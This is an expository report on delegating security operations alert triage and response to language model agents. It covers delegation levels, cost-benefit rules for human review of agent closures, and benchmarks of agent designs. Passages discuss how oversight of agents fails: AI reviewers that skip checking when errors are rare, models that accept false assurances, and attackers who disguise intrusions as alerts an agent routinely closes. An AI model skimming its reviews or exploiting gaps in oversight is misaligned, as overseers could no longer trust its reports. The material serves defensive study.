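# Deciding which security operations tasks to delegate to language model agents

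## Security operations work and what it means to delegate it

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. Some organizations staff their own, and others pay an outside provider. Most of the work starts with alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some activity matches a suspicious pattern. A SOC may receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. These teams have begun to hand parts of the work to language model agents, which call tools, such as log searches, in a loop until they reach an answer or finish a task. Delegating to an agent can mean anything from letting it fetch log entries to letting it disconnect a machine from the network.

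### From alert to report

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the SOC of a large university, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts during a study of about fourteen months. One rule there fires when a campus machine connects to a default address of Cloudflare's tunnel service, which makes a computer on a private network reachable from the internet. The rule fires whether the tunnel was set up by an intruder, who might want a way back in, or by a student, who might be running a hobby server.

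The alert becomes a ticket, and a tier 1 analyst triages it, which means taking a first look and either closing it as harmless or escalating it for deeper investigation. To decide, the analyst checks the outside address against services that track malicious sites, then searches the SIEM, the system that collects the organization's logs, to find which internal address made the connection. Because the network lends addresses out temporarily, the analyst then has to look up which device held that address at the time, and after that whose device it is. Each lookup needs the result of the one before. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting, and only a small fraction of it on judgment.

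The analyst writes up the evidence and either closes the ticket or escalates it. According to *Ask Me Anything* (2017), an older account of SOC work, tier 1 analysts typically have little or no authority to act against a suspected attack. They open a case and assign it to an investigator.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reconstructs a real intrusion from the defenders' side. It happened in November 2021 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing center in Illinois. At 03:42 an attacker entered a database server through an account that had no password, and no alert fired. Two minutes later the server began scanning outside machines, which set off the first alert. At 07:11, after about 1,100 alerts, an analyst recognized the intrusion and cut the server off. About an hour later the team confirmed that a file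 the attacker had downloaded was malicious. By evening it had blocked outside access to the database service on some other servers, and six weeks later it restored a copy of the compromised machine for forensic work.

SOCs divide these later steps in different ways. In *SAIBERSOC* (2020), tier 2 plans containment and recovery, and tier 3 handles threats to critical operations. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), tier 2 investigates, and tier 3 does forensics and threat hunting (searching for intruders that no alert has revealed). *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adds a tier 4 for policy, risk and compliance.

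### Benign triggers

The student's tunnel is a benign trigger because the rule detected the activity it was written to detect, and that activity was legitimate. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, one of whom gave the figure in the title. When asked what "false positive" meant, practitioners separated alarms with no security event behind them from correct alarms that the organization had a business reason to ignore. One interviewee said that benign triggers were the usual case. A rule that detects outdated versions of Java, for example, is always right but fires constantly, because many companies run outdated Java. Another SOC alarm, for database attacks, goes off whenever one customer sells a piece of furniture called a drop table, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. This looks more like a bad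 rule than a benign trigger, since nobody has issued the command.

Yang and colleagues examined 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022. They attributed 49% to benign triggers and 27% to failed attack attempts, and could not explain 24%. True attacks, meaning successful compromises, accounted for 1,114 alerts, or 0.01%. The database intrusion set off 1,101 alerts, so if the two counts cover the same alerts, nearly all the true-attack alerts came from one night. The center runs an open research network, and the data exclude alerts from software on individual machines, so the proportions will differ elsewhere. The network alerts could not reveal 4 of the 11 true attacks between 2018 and 2022, and triage by a person or a machine cannot recover attacks that never reach the queue.

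Benign triggers are hard to automate away because the logs often lack the fact needed to settle them. Banstola and colleagues' agent marked 40 tickets as uncertain. Analysts closed 26 of them as benign, including 15 from the tunnel rule. The analysts knew that students run tunnels, but the agent couldn't get that fact from any of its tools.

### Where penetration testing comes in

Penetration testing is an authorized attack on an organization's own systems to find weaknesses before an intruder does. A tester can miss a real weakness or report one that does not exist, and these errors resemble those made in triage.

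Security operations also includes testing whether defenses detect attacks. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) lists red team specialists, who carry out attacks to find blind spots in detection rules, among the roles in a SOC. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) recommends regular exercises, in-house or with outside penetration testers, to confirm that the SIEM raises alerts when it should.

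Attacks by hired security testers land in the same queue as those by real attackers. A post on Google's security forum describes an alert about a command hidden in a web request, which an analyst traces to a firm that the organization had hired. The rule correctly detected a hostile technique, but the firm meant no harm. How the analyst labels such cases changes the statistics. If 60 of 100 alerts are real attacks and another 25 are harmless activity that the rule was meant to detect, the tool's success rate is 85% when those 25 count as correct detections and 60% when they don't. The post proposes a separate label for tests and warns against silencing these alerts, since an attacker could copy a tester's markings. Scoring an agent against a SOC's old tickets also builds the analysts' labeling habits into the score.

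### How an agent works an alert

A language model only produces text, and a program around it turns it into an agent. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as one for all logins by one user in a given hour, the program runs the search, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes a verdict or reaches its limit on calls.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a test environment in which agents investigate alerts using a working SIEM. The agent can fetch other alerts by rule, machine and time, follow a user name or address through the records, count alerts, look for spikes and rare combinations, and look up which machine an identifier belongs to. One alert reported a successful login to a mailbox from an internal address, with a severity of 3 out of 15.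 The agent searched the account's history, found seven successful logins from that address within three minutes, and concluded with 95% confidence that this was an attack, reasoning that no person logs in that often. It had fetched the evidence it needed but misread it. There had been no failed attempts or outside logins, and a mail program that keeps reconnecting leaves the same pattern. A second call to the model, which saw the evidence but not the first call's reasoning, raised this objection, and a third call correctly closed the alert.

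Commercial products follow the same cycle. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that by default waits five minutes after an alert for late log entries, then runs for about a minute on average. If it first assesses the alert as low-risk, it stops. Otherwise it runs searches, looks for gaps in what it has found, revises its plan, and returns a verdict of true or false positive with a confidence level and an explanation.

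Automation in security operations predates language model agents. SOAR platforms (security orchestration, automation and response) already run playbooks without human involvement. A playbook responds to a specific event with a predefined set of actions, such as isolating a machine, blocking traffic or revoking a password. At the supercomputing center, an automatic router blocked the addresses behind 45% of the alerts in the later period. Yang and colleagues counted about two in five of the alerts it handled as benign triggers.

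A playbook's author chooses its steps before any alert arrives, so a colleague can read it and know everything it will do. An agent chooses each search after reading the last result, so people can list only its tools in advance. Banstola and colleagues therefore limited the damage their agent could do by giving it only read-only tools, so a failed run wasted an investigation but changed nothing in the SOC's systems. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction in penetration testing between scanners that execute predefined patterns and agents that adjust their strategy as they go. Google's *Agentic Automation* combines playbooks and agents by using the agent's verdict and confidence score as inputs to later playbook steps.

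### Four levels of delegation

A team can hand over a task at one of four levels.

1. The agent gathers evidence, and a person draws the conclusion. An example is tracing an internal address to a device and its owner.
2. The agent proposes a verdict, and the alert stays open until a person accepts or rejects it. An analyst who reads the Google agent's assessment before closing the ticket works this way.
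3. The agent decides under review. Its decision takes effect, and a person looks over the decisions and can reverse them. Mohsin and colleagues give the example of software that deletes phishing messages from mailboxes while analysts check on it periodically.
4. The agent decides or acts alone. Google's *Triage and respond to cases* describes an alert about a suspicious PowerShell command (PowerShell is a Windows scripting tool) where a confident true-positive verdict from the agent starts the playbook's remediation steps.

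Level 4 also covers the close-without-review rule, under which the agent closes alerts it judges harmless without a person seeing them. The idea predates language model agents. *CORTEX* (2025) describes an earlier system, AACT, that learned from analysts' past actions to close benign alerts automatically. A wrongly closed alert is harder to notice than a wrongly isolated machine, whose owner will soon complain.

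The level depends on the task and the workflow around it. The same Google triage agent is at level 2 when an analyst reads its verdict and at level 4 when a playbook acts on it. Levels 3 and 4 can also differ little in practice, since a reviewer who opens one closed alert in a thousand does almost no reviewing.

Other scales divide the same range differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Mohsin and colleagues also define five levels, starting from fully manual work, and offer a formula for choosing among them, A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T). A is autonomy, C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the system, all between 0 and 1, and the λs are weights. With both weights at 0.5, a complexity of 0.4, a high risk of 0.8 and trust at 0.5, A is 0.7,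 which on their scale lets the system act while analysts supervise. If trust rises to 0.9, A becomes 0.94, which is full autonomy for the same risky task. At full trust, risk has no effect on A. Trust is a weighted sum of the system's explainability, past performance and certainty, so better explanations would increase its autonomy even if it made as many mistakes as before.

### Counting the errors

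The alternative is to start from the mistakes. Tsegai and colleagues ran the three-call design from the mailbox example, which they named AIDA, on 1,247 alerts with known answers. Their published rates work out to these counts:

| | Agent escalated | Agent closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-related | 218 | 7 | 225 |
| Harmless | 12 | 1,010 | 1,022 |
| Total | 230 | 1,017 | 1,247 |

The 7 false negatives are real attacks that the agent judged harmless. The 12 false positives are harmless events that it judged to be attacks. Recall is the share of real attacks that the agent caught, 218 of 225, or 96.9%. Precision is the share of its "attack" verdicts that were correct, 218 of 230, or 94.8%. The base rate is the share of all alerts that are real attacks, 225 of 1,247, or 18%.

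An agent can have high precision but much lower recall. A simpler agent run on the same alerts missed 91 attacks, a recall of 59.6%, but its precision was about 99% because it almost never escalated anything harmless. Precision alone is a poor guide because a missed attack usually does far more harm than a false alarm.

The base rate depends on what counts as an attack. Of the 225 attack-related alerts, 220 came from an attacker probing websites for hidden directories and weak WordPress installations. Yang and colleagues classify probing that doesn't lead to a break-in as an attempt. Counting attempts as attacks would have raised their base rate from 0.01% to 27%.

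All these measures need ground truth, meaning a correct label for each alert, established independently of the agent. Test data include these labels. In a working SOC the closest substitute is often the analyst's own verdict, so Ndichu and colleagues treat the true label and the analyst's label as separate quantities. They also define an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. Mohsin and colleagues cite a survey in which teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them, so an agent that misses some attacks may still be reviewing alerts that nobody would otherwise have read.

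The evidence used to choose a level of delegation for each task has to match that level. The table above applies to level 4, where the 7 missed attacks would stay missed. At level 2, the evidence has to show how many of those 7 an analyst would catch by reading the agent's reasons for closing them, which can't be determined by counting the agent's own errors.

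## The theory of error costs, base rates and human review

Engineers were deciding how much of a job to give to a machine long before language models existed, mostly in cockpits, power stations and factories. Much of their theory applies to alert triage. Combined with some arithmetic about rare events, it gives a rule for when a person should review an alert that an agent has closed.

### Dividing a job between people and machines

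Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a job into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. A SOC might automate nearly all the address lookups for a tunnel alert and let an analyst decide whether to block the machine. An old-style playbook that blocks an address whenever a rule fires automates the action fully and the analysis hardly at all.

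Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) choose a degree of automation mainly by its effect on the operator, including workload, complacency and loss of skill, and then by reliability and the cost of errors. They reason that automation changes human work and does not simply replace it. An analyst who used to trace tunnel connections and now reads an agent's account of them has a different job, and may slowly lose the ability to do the old one.

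In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The four functions are therefore more useful for describing a design than for predicting how a shift of analysts will perform with it.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a numerical criterion for choosing between a person and a machine. The criterion uses each one's probabilities of a miss and a false alarm, the prior probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 alerts are attacks. An agent that catches 95% of attacks and escalates 10% of harmless alerts would miss one attack and escalate 98 harmless alerts. An analyst who catches 90% of attacks and escalates 5% of harmless alerts would miss two and escalate 49. If each needless investigation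 costs $50, the agent's extra false alarms cost $2,450. Counting only the cost of errors, the agent is the better choice if a missed attack costs more than that.

SOCs usually have an analyst review the agent's work instead of choosing between the two, and reviewing may change the analyst's own error rate.

### Omission and commission errors

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described three ways automation can go wrong. Misuse is over-reliance, where people stop monitoring the machine or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting a machine that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Abuse is automating a function without regard for the people around it, which leaves the operator with whatever the machine doesn't do.

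*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, defines two errors that follow from over-reliance on automated aids. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without verifying it or despite contrary evidence.

In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Some had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, and the experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the instruments never were. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, against 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against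 84. An average score would therefore have favored the aid and hidden the harm it did on the events it got wrong, which in a SOC could be the attacks.

The same two errors occur in triage. An analyst makes an omission error if the agent's summary leaves out a login from abroad and the analyst never looks for one. Isolating an uncompromised server because the agent recommended it is a commission error. Accepting a wrong verdict of "harmless" also fits the definition of a commission error, although the result is a missed attack. Neither error can occur under a close-without-review rule, because no analyst sees the alerts it closes.

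Commission and omission errors have different remedies. In a second experiment, Skitka warned some students about both. They made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, against 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they made just as many omission errors as those students.

### Base rates

Parasuraman and Riley link disuse to base rates. Designers often trade false alarms against misses without considering how rare the condition is, and operators then start ignoring the alarms. Axelsson (2000) applies base rates to security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using the example of a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If ten records make one event, two of the site's 100,000 daily events are intrusions.

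Precision depends on the base rate b, the recall R, and the false-alarm rate f, which is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm.

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)f)

If a system records about 100,000 events a day and about two are intrusions, a detector that catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless events produces about one false alarm a day, for a precision of 66%. Lowering recall to 70% lowers precision to 58%. If the detector still catches every intrusion but raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless events, it produces about 100 false alarms a day, and precision falls to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits intrusion detection.

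The low base rate also makes decisions not to act on alerts look better than they are. Axelsson calculated that when a detector raises no alarm, the probability that there is no intrusion is close to 1, whatever the detection rate. On his figures, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.998% of the time.

The same thing happens with an agent that closes alerts. Tsegai and colleagues report negative predictive value, the share of closed alerts that are harmless. For AIDA, this was 1,010 of 1,017 closed alerts, or 99.3%. An agent that closed every alert would have scored 82% on the same data. It would score 98% where 2% of alerts are attacks, and 99.99% at the supercomputing center's base rate. A vendor's claim that 99% of its agent's closures are correct therefore means little without the base rate.

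### When a second look at a closed alert pays

Suppose an agent has closed an alert, and a person could review it at a cost of r. The review changes the outcome only if the alert is an attack, which has probability p, and the reviewer recognizes it, which has probability c. It then avoids the loss from a miss, L. The expected saving is p × c × L, so review pays when

p × c × L > r.

Here p is one minus the negative predictive value. If reviewers never made mistakes, c would be 1 and the condition would be p > r/L. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes this as the standard cost-loss model.

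Of the same 1,000 alerts, the same agent escalates 117, of which 19 are attacks and 98 are harmless. It closes the other 883, one of which is an attack, so p, the probability that a closed alert is an attack, is 1 in 883. At $10 per review, reviewing all 883 costs $8,830. If the reviewer would catch the attack 80% of the time, this is worth the cost when L, the loss from a missed attack, exceeds about $11,000. If the reviewer would catch it only half the time, L has to exceed about $17,700.

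The base rate moves these thresholds far more than the reviewer's skill does:

| Setting | Closed alerts per missed attack | Break-even L, c = 0.8 | Break-even L, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 2% attacks | 883 | $11,000 | $17,700 |
| Same agent, 0.01% attacks | about 180,000 | $2.25 million | $3.6 million |
| AIDA on its test alerts, 18% attacks | 145 | $1,800 | $2,900 |

The 0.01% row takes its base rate from the supercomputing center, where nearly all the true-attack alerts came from a single intrusion. An agent could miss many of those alerts and still reveal the intrusion by escalating one, so a per-alert break-even figure understates how often review is worthwhile there.

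**Verification cost.** The break-even loss depends on r and c only through the ratio r/c, so a cheaper check helps if the catch rate falls by a smaller proportion than the cost. If an analyst has to repeat the agent's searches, the review might cost $40, which raises the break-even loss in the worked example to about $44,000. Reading the agent's evidence might cost only $2, but it would not reveal anything the agent failed to search for. If it catches one miss in five, the break-even loss is about $8,800, not much lower than for the $10 review that catches four in five.

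The cost of a review also includes the other work the analyst could have done in that time. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, each extra minute of checking delays the tasks waiting behind it, so reviewers become more selective as the queue grows. Reviewers can also reopen alerts that the agent closed correctly. If they reopened 5% of the harmless alerts, and each needless investigation cost $50, the effective cost of a review would rise from $10 to about $12.50 and the break-even loss to about $13,800.

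**Choosing which alerts to review.** A team can review some alerts and skip the rest. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that a team with a fixed number of reviews does best by taking the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each further review saves less. Suppose the agent marks 50 of its 883 closures as doubtful, and the missed attack has a 60% chance of being among them. Reviewing those 50 pays once L exceeds about $1,000, while reviewing the other 833 pays only above about $26,000. Choosing reviews this way helps only if the agent's doubts are related to its mistakes.

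*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also arrives at partial review, but from a conceptual model in which errors build on earlier unreviewed actions. This might happen if a triage agent treated its own past closures as precedent. When the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of a review, the lowest-cost policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. When the harm rises to 80% of the review cost, that share drops to 8%. These numbers come from illustrative parameters, not data.

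**Changing the agent's cutoff.** A SOC can also reduce p by having the agent escalate at a lower level of suspicion. If a needless investigation costs F, the agent should escalate when the probability of an attack exceeds F / (F + L). Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, set L at ten times F, which puts the cutoff at 9.09%. They tested this cutoff on a public set of network records, using a conventional classifier whose probabilities had been adjusted to match observed frequencies. Lowering the cutoff from 50% to 9.09% reduced misses from 27,400 to 77 and raised false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007.

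The simulation included no analysts, because each "interface" was a fixed cutoff. A separate safety rule escalated alerts with probabilities between 45% and 55%, but it could not have changed any decision because those alerts were already far above the 9.09% cutoff. If L were $11,000 and F were $50, the cutoff would be about 0.45%, and few classifiers can reliably tell a 0.3% risk from a 0.6% one.

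L, the damage that a review would prevent, depends on how soon someone would otherwise discover the intrusion. In the worked example, if an intruder does $1,000 of damage a day, review pays only when the intruder would otherwise go unnoticed for more than eleven days. It isn't worth it if another detection tool would raise the alarm the next day. *CORTEX* cites a 2025 IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. At $1,000 a day, that would be $241,000 of damage, but the figure overstates the time to discovery because it includes containment.

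The review also has to happen early. A reviewer who opens the alert a week later cannot prevent the first week's damage, and damage may not accumulate evenly. The intruder in the supercomputing center's database server began scanning outside machines within two minutes.

### Actions that change something

When an agent locks an account or isolates a machine, the question is whether a person should approve the action first. Let q be the chance that the action is wrong, H the harm it does before someone undoes it, and D the extra damage a real attacker does while the agent waits. Approval pays when

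q × c × H > r + (1 − q) × D,

where c is now the chance that the approver stops a wrong action.

Suppose the agent is wrong 5% of the time and a human approver would stop four out of five wrong actions. Wrongly locking an employee out for an hour might cost $200, so approval saves $8 on average, which is less than the $10 that approval costs even if waiting does no damage. Wrongly isolating the server that takes customer orders might cost $100,000, so approval saves $4,000 on average. If waiting would allow a real attacker to do $2,000 in damage, the agent should wait for approval. If the attacker is encrypting files and waiting would cost $5,000, the agent should act at once, even though a mistake would be expensive.

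H depends on how easily an action can be undone. The help desk can restore a locked account in minutes, but it can't restore deleted files that have no backup. A team can reduce H without improving the agent, for example by making locks expire after an hour or by quarantining files instead of deleting them.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that an agent's imperfect check of its own work is useful only in a middle range of stakes, because outside that range the result could not change the decision. Suppose that declining to act costs $500, and that the agent has a 10% chance of being wrong, which a reassuring check lowers to 1% and a worrying one raises to 60%. If a wrong action would cost less than about $830, the agent should act whatever the check shows, since 60% of $830 is about $500. If it would cost more than $50,000, the agent should always decline. A check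 that never cleared a wrong action would stay useful however high the stakes, provided that it cost less than $450.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulates the trade-off between speed and error by feeding a triage model's verdicts on 73 attack cases from a two-day run into a response simulator. When a person reviewed every alert, the simulated SOC contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. In the automatic version, the model isolated a user or machine as soon as it was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed alerts it judged benign, and left the rest to a person. This version contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, with six reviews a day. Two of its 16 isolations a day were triggered by harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an incident.

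Over two days the automatic version saved 140 reviews, worth $1,400 at $10 each, and left 15 more attacks uncontained. Leaving aside the value of faster containment and the harm from wrongful isolations, it saves money only if an uncontained attack costs less than about $93. A SOC could separate the two decisions this version combines, letting the agent isolate machines on confident verdicts while a person still reviews everything it judges benign.

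A delayed response can also be a deliberate policy. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzes waiting-time policies for cases where few users are hackers, so acting on every signal costs too much, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

### Where the theory fails

SOCs rarely know p, and Axelsson called his own probabilities subjective. To measure p, a SOC has to look for attacks among the alerts its agent closed. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, makes the general point that zero observed errors still leave an upper bound on risk above zero. If a team reviews 300 closed alerts and finds no attack, p could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. The break-even loss at 1% is $1,250, compared with $11,000 in the worked example.

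L is no easier to estimate, because a stolen student password and a ransomware infection can begin with similar alerts, and a few disasters dominate any average. A SOC can avoid part of this problem by applying the rule in reverse and asking whether a miss on a given kind of machine could plausibly cost more than $11,000. The answer is clearly yes for the server that holds everyone's passwords, but it may be less clear for a laboratory workstation.

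The catch rate also tends to fall as p falls. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this by telling AI reviewers how often the drafts they were checking contained errors. At an error rate of 5%, 54% of reviewers checked every line, while at 2%, three in four checked nothing. This is not direct evidence about people, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar tendency in human reviewers, for whom skimming is a rational choice when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. In the worked example only 0.11% of the closed alerts are attacks, so a value of c from an experiment in which a third of the verdicts were wrong would probably be too high.

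The most serious problem is that the agent and the analyst tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose an agent misses 5% of attacks and an analyst working alone misses 10%. If their misses were independent, only 0.5% of attacks would get past both. But an agent often misses an attack because the logs lack the deciding fact, and the analyst reads the same logs. If the analyst misses every attack the agent missed, 5% get past both, ten times as many. So c must be the analyst's catch rate on the attacks this agent misses, which may be much lower than the analyst's overall catch rate.

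Several alerts from one intrusion give less protection if the agent tends to make the same mistake on each. If an intrusion sets off five alerts and an agent with 95% recall makes independent errors on them, the chance of missing all five is about three in ten million. If the agent always gets all five right or all five wrong, the chance is 5%.

Adding reviewers may not help either. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both students were responsible for monitoring. The pairs made no fewer omission errors, although the second student in each pair also had to solve arithmetic problems.

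A second language model can also inherit errors. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models source code to audit along with notes from an analysis tool, some of them false. False assurances that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real weaknesses by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models searched for the check reported missing and found it. Verifying each note in a separate call recovered 12 points for one model and about half that for another, where the gain was not statistically significant. A reviewing model may similarly accept a triage agent's mistaken finding that a login was routine.

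Attackers can also change p. Axelsson noted that vendors cannot keep their detection signatures secret, and that capable intruders vary their techniques to avoid matching them. An intruder who learns which kinds of alert a SOC's agent closes can make an attack look like one of those, which raises p for the alerts the SOC had the best reason to stop reviewing.

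## Benchmarks of agents that triage alerts on their own

A triage benchmark gives an agent alerts whose correct verdicts the testers already know, and counts how many it gets wrong. No analyst reviews the agent's work, so the results apply most directly to level 4, especially the close-without-review rule. Published miss rates range from zero to about 90%, depending on the model and the software around it. GPT-4.1 has had miss rates of both 3% and 70% on the same alerts.

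### Five ways to run one model

The two GPT-4.1 figures come from ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026. They replayed four days of logs from public recordings of a staged network attack, in their original order, into a working copy of Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. Wazuh's detection rules then raised alerts as they would have at the time. The recordings mark which events belonged to the attack, so the researchers could label each alert and hide the label from the agent. Their sample is the 1,247 alerts mentioned earlier, 225 of them attack-related.

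Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organizing the investigation of an alert. The agent starts with one alert and a set of search tools and has to decide what to look up, whereas the testers in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) give it the relevant evidence. All five setups used the April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with the same tools and alerts.

| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Searches allowed | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
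|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and answers in one pass | 3 | 91 (40%) |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 5 | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 5 per run | 122 (54%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes and revises its own verdict | 7 | 115 (51%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 10 | 158 (70%) |

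Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, missed the fewest attacks and used the fewest tokens (fragments of words). It processed about 5,000 tokens per alert, while Chain-of-Verification processed about 33,000. The order of the other four is uncertain, but each got significantly more alerts wrong than Direct-Prompt.

### Why the agents closed real attacks

The researchers compared the missed attacks using transcripts of all 6,235 investigations, and the clearest pattern involved empty searches. ReAct closed 99% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30% when at least one did. The agents often treated an empty result as a reason to close the alert, although it shows only that one query matched nothing, perhaps because it covered the wrong hour or used the wrong name.

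Across the five designs, agents closed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attack alerts after investigations that found no records. These closures were correct 82% of the time, no better than closing alerts at random.

Searching more often made results worse, since each search was another chance to find nothing. ReAct escalated 87% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty and 12% after two empty results. On the 120 attack alerts where both ReAct and Direct-Prompt found records, they performed about equally, with ReAct escalating 79 and Direct-Prompt 85. Empty searches account for only about a third of the 602 misses. In the rest, the agent retrieved records but closed the alert anyway.

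Self-review made the agent's verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 correct ones wrong. Self-Refine mostly reopened harmless alerts, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification dropped real attacks, which reduced the number it caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the review had retrieved no new record, so the agent was reinterpreting evidence it had already judged.

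The third cause was that the agents searched no harder before closing an alert than before escalating it. Closing ends the investigation, so it should require more evidence. In all five designs, the number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%, and four of the five found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

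The designs often missed different attacks. All five missed 26 of the 225 attack alerts, compared with about nine if their misses had been independent. Their errors therefore overlap, but much less than if a second reviewer missed everything the first one missed. A SOC that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would have caught the other 199 attack alerts (88%), but would also have escalated 143 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

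### AIDA

Tsegai and colleagues built AIDA, the design behind the mailbox example, to remove these three causes. It handles an alert in four steps.

1. The Strategist, a call to the language model, reads the alert and requests up to five searches. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs them and adds each result to a ledger that no later step can overwrite. It records a search that matched nothing differently from one that failed to run.
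2. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the ledger entries that support it. Once it has used its five searches, it has to commit.
3. The Adversary, a separate call, receives the alert, the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for evidence that is missing.
4. The Judge makes the final decision or orders another round of searches to fill a specific gap, up to three rounds in all. Escalating requires concrete evidence of an attack. Closing requires either evidence that explains the activity as harmless or a search thorough enough to justify stopping.

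With GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, and it always retrieved at least one record before closing an attack alert.

The result is limited evidence of how well AIDA handles attacks other than web scanning. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts from an attacker probing websites, all from one recorded scenario. It caught only one of the other five alerts, missing all three scans for network services and one of the two alerts in which the attacker used an administrator command to gain more control of a machine. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but an intruder who has already gained access matters more to a SOC than one who is still scanning.

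The sample is also easier than it looks. Two Wazuh rules about web server errors produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. The filter would be useless on most real networks, where broken links set off the same rules.

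It is also unclear how much the debate between the three calls contributes. The researchers reran AIDA on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attack-related, with some of the roles removed. The Strategist alone and the full design each missed four attacks. The full design raised one false alarm, compared with five for the Strategist alone, but processed about five and a half times as much text. In the main test, the Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist wanted to escalate. The review stages caught none of the seven attacks that the Strategist missed.

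Most of the improvement over Direct-Prompt must come from the Strategist's instructions and the way the Executor presents results, but the researchers did not test the two separately. The instructions tell the Strategist that a missed attack is far worse than a needless escalation, and that finding no events related to a scanning alert does not make it harmless, because the text of the alert may be the only sign of an attack. This advice suits scanning alerts, which make up nearly all the attacks in the test. The researchers adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario.

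A second scenario provides a partial check. It covers five days, includes password cracking and data theft, and has 337 alerts, about 6% of them attack-related. With the same instructions, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. The missed alert came from a scan in which the attacker requested each address only once, so a search for one address found only the original alert. In all three calls, the model treated that result as complete.

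### Filtering alerts in a simulated company

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, from November 2026, tests a language model later in the process, after conventional software has combined weak signals about the same person or machine into alerts. Its simulated company has 200 employees and 35 log sources. The model receives each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and a record of who owns which device. It can close the alert if it is at least 70% confident that the activity is harmless.

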